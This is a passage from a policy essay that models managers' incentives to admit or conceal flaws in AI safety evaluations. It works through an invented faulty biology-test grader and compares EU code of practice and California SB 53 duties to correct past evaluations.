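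In the earlier model, admitting a flaw would cost a manager with 1,000 decisions at stake $12 million, while concealing it had an expected cost of $6.9 million. A register would make each decision cheaper to find and reopen. Suppose it cuts c, the cost per decision, from $10,000 to $4,000. Admission then costs 2 + 0.004 × 1,000, or $6 million. The penalty for a cover-up is three times that, or $18 million, still below the $20 million limit on what the manager can lose. With a 34.4 percent chance of exposure over four years, concealment has an expected cost of $6.2 million, slightly more than admission.

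Alternatively, blind tests, data retention and a good channel for reporting problems might raise the yearly chance of exposure from 10 to 25 percent. The chance of exposure over four years would then be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68.4 percent, and the expected cost of concealment would be $13.7 million.

| Change, with N at 1,000 | Cost of admitting ($ millions) | Expected cost of concealing ($ millions) | Cheaper choice | Decisions at which concealing becomes cheaper |
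|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.9 | Conceal | About 490 |
| Register | 6.0 | 6.2 | Admit | About 1,220 |
| More exposure | 12.0 | 13.7 | Admit | About 1,170 |
| Both | 6.0 | 12.3 | Admit | About 2,920 |

Either change is enough to make admitting a flaw the better choice for the organization, but the register does so only narrowly. If people punished a cover-up 2.9 times as harshly as a mistake, instead of three times, concealing the flaw would again be slightly better. Making both changes leaves much more room for error in these invented numbers.

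Even together, the two changes fail when enough decisions rely on a test. The Massachusetts breath tests affected about 27,000 people, far beyond the last switching point in the table. For tests like that, someone has to reduce what the manager personally loses by speaking up.

### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much lower the penalty should be for those who report themselves. Suppose a factory that spills a pollutant faces a $1 million fine and a 20 percent chance of being caught. Its expected fine for staying silent is $200,000, so it will report the spill if the fine for doing so is $200,000 or slightly less.

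The discount does not make factories careless, because a spill still costs them about $200,000 on average. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate factories that have confessed. A factory that dislikes risk also benefits, since it pays a fixed amount instead of facing a chance of a much larger fine.

In general, if p is the chance of getting caught and s is the fine for those caught, a person will report when the fine for reporting is no more than p × s. A much lower fine for reporting would encourage reports but also weaken the reason to prevent spills. If there is no chance of getting caught, p × s is zero and even a small fine for reporting would keep people quiet, so leniency cannot replace inspections.

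In the cost model, a manager who hides a flaw in a heavily used test faces a 34.4 percent chance of losing $20 million. An employer that wants the flaw reported should therefore keep the manager's loss from reporting it below $6.9 million. If the yearly chance of exposure rises to 25 percent, reporting would still be cheaper than hiding the flaw at a loss of up to $13.7 million. A company that is better at finding flaws can therefore be less lenient with people who report them.

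A company could promise that nobody will lose a job or bonus for reporting an honest mistake within ten days of discovering it. It could also pay for look-back reviews from a central budget rather than the test owner's. But it cannot promise that outsiders won't sue or that colleagues won't think less of the person who reports. Kaplow and Shavell assumed that people know what they have to report, but a manager may not know that a test is flawed.

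### An invented example: a biology test with a faulty grader

This example is invented. A developer tests its models with 200 open-ended questions about laboratory work that could help someone make a biological weapon. An AI grader compares each answer with an answer key. A model that scores at least 60 percent must have extra safeguards. Six models, A to F, scored below 60 percent, and the developer released them all without those safeguards.

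During a routine blind test, the quality team adds 50 answers that biologists know to be correct to the grading queue. The grader rejects ten of them, mostly because they describe the right procedure in different words from the answer key. The best estimate is that it rejects 20 percent of correct answers, but with only 50 answers tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

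The test's owner thinks the planted answers were badly worded and wants to adjust the grader for the next model without mentioning the earlier models. A member of the quality team takes the question to the chief risk officer through the warning channel. If the grader rejects 20 percent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, each model got four-fifths of the score it deserved. The officer divides the reported scores by 0.8 to get the best estimate, and by 0.67 to get the worst plausible case.

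| Model | Reported score (%) | Best estimate (%) | Worst plausible case (%) | Score after regrading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 38 | 45 | Not regraded |
| B | 36 | 45 | 54 | Not regraded |
| C | 41 | 51 | 61 | 50 |
| D | 46 | 58 | 69 | 58 |
| E | 50 | 63 | 75 | 63 |
| F | 54 | 68 | 81 | 66 |

Models A and B stay below 60 percent even in the worst case, so the flaw could not have changed the decision about them. The other four could have crossed the threshold. The developer kept their answers, so it doesn't have to run the models again. Two biologists separately mark the 418 answers from C, D, E and F that the grader rejected. They also mark 100 that it accepted, in case it accepted wrong answers too. At ten minutes an answer, the marking takes about 170 hours between them. They conclude that E and F should have had the extra safeguards.

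The register lists a regulator and two other developers that also relied on the scores or borrowed the grader. Within a week of the blind test, they all receive a warning that scores may be too low. An outside evaluator that had cited E's score corrects its own report, as its contract allows.

Model F runs only on the developer's computers, so the developer adds the safeguards that week as a precaution and keeps them after the regrading. The developer had published Model E's weights, so it cannot add safeguards to the copies that other people have downloaded, and can only warn the regulator and the companies that host the model. A second method would have been most useful before that release, because the release is the one decision the developer cannot undo.

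Six weeks after the blind test, the developer sends out the corrected scores and adds them to its correction log. The two developers that borrowed the grader then have to check their own releases.

### What the EU code requires

Among current rules and proposals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a developer to correct a past evaluation. Under its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers give the EU's AI Office a Model Report justifying each model's release. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined." One of the code's examples is a development suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The faulty biology grader would meet this condition for models E and F, so the developer would have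 to reassess their risks and record what had changed, why and when.

The code also deals with one kind of error cascade. A developer may skip parts of the assessment for a model that is similar to, and no more capable than, one it has already found acceptably safe. If the older model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or complete the parts it skipped. If the developer had justified smaller models by comparing them with E, it would have to justify them again.

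These duties have weak deadlines. The developer must finish an update within a "reasonable amount of time" and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A report counts as confirmed only after the company's own approvers sign off, so a slow internal review also delays the notice. The developer must publish a summary of the update only as far as needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The code does not require the developer to notify other developers that used the same test.

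Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for ten years, but a Model Report needs only five random samples from each evaluation unless the AI Office asks for more. In the biology example, the grader wrongly rejected 13 percent of E's answers. Five random samples would include at least one of those answers only about half the time.

Some of the code's other terms resemble the safeguards above. A large developer can meet the code's standard for allocating responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. Developers also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules when testing released models, and normally not to block publication of findings for more than 30 business days. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make reporting less risky.

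According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2, 2026.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It does not expressly require them to correct a summary if the underlying test later turns out to be flawed. Developers must also regularly give the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, "with written updates, as appropriate." Those updates might include corrections, but only to the summaries about internal use.

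SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest report based on the faulty biology grader would probably qualify for the exception. A developer that repeated the old scores after finding the fault would have a much weaker defense. It is less clear whether the developer could leave the old report online and say nothing.

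A faulty grader would not count as a critical safety incident either, because the law reserves that term for events such as deaths from a loss of control or a model deceiving its developer in dangerous ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and "may" amend the report if they learn more later.

The law is stronger on warnings and redactions. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the warnings with directors every quarter. However, the channel is for "specific and substantial" dangers or violations of the law, and an employee who finds a grading error may not know whether it qualifies. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.

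An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch." The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the requirements for large developers apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill also does not protect outside evaluators from legal threats, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had suggested such protection.

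### What current proposals would add

Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing system in which independent auditors would examine a developer's private records and publish their conclusions. Each conclusion would lapse if stated conditions changed, such as the model version, its safety settings or the way the company deploys it. Auditors could easily add the condition that the grader agrees with human experts, so that a failed blind test would automatically suspend the conclusion. None of the eight main recommendations requires correcting an audit whose method proves wrong, but they do include a body to oversee auditors, which could have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

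A reporting system could help someone outside a company who finds a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. They built a tool that can send one report to several developers and databases at once, which would suit a benchmark that many companies share. But they define a flaw as a problem with an AI system, so a faulty grader may not count. The tool also leaves recipients to decide whether to correct anything.

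Reporting standards are more likely to prevent a flaw than to correct it. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues covers whether a developer has compared an AI grader with human graders or other AI graders. A comparison with biologists could have exposed the invented biology grader before the first release. The checklist also covers what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, but its summary has no item on correcting an earlier report. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international group of government evaluators, recommends having people spot-check AI graders and disclosing the method, but gives no instructions for correcting a published result.

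### Could a duty to disclose discourage looking?

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that if a company must disclose every material flaw it finds, its lawyers may advise it not to look. The cost model supports this objection. Suppose people forgive a manager who never knew about a flaw, so that exposure costs that manager no more than an admission would have. With 1,000 decisions and a register, a manager who looks, finds a flaw and admits it loses $6 million. A manager who never looks has a 34.4 percent chance of losing the same amount, an expected loss of $2.1 million. A register can therefore encourage managers to admit the flaws they know about but still leave them better off not knowing.

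Crime laboratories offer some weak support for this worry. Most have a duty under ISO/IEC 17025 to notify customers about faulty work where necessary, and few use blind tests. But blind tests are also hard to arrange, so the duty to notify may have little to do with why few labs use them.

The best response is to take the decision to look for flaws away from the people who would have to disclose the result. A quality team or outside evaluator can run blind tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not the test's owner wants them. The company can treat a manager who blocks or skips a check as if they had hidden a flaw. In the model, this raises the expected cost of not looking from $2.1 million to $6.2 million, slightly more than the cost of admission. The expense of the check could still make not looking cheaper, but if the yearly chance of exposure rises to 25 percent, the expected cost of not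 looking rises to $12.3 million.

SB 53 could reward ignorance too, because a developer that never checked its grader can more easily claim good faith than one that checked and found a fault. The success of that claim would depend largely on whether a court thought it reasonable not to check. But the law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer that promised quarterly blind tests of its grader and then skipped them could face a penalty even if the grader turned out to be sound.
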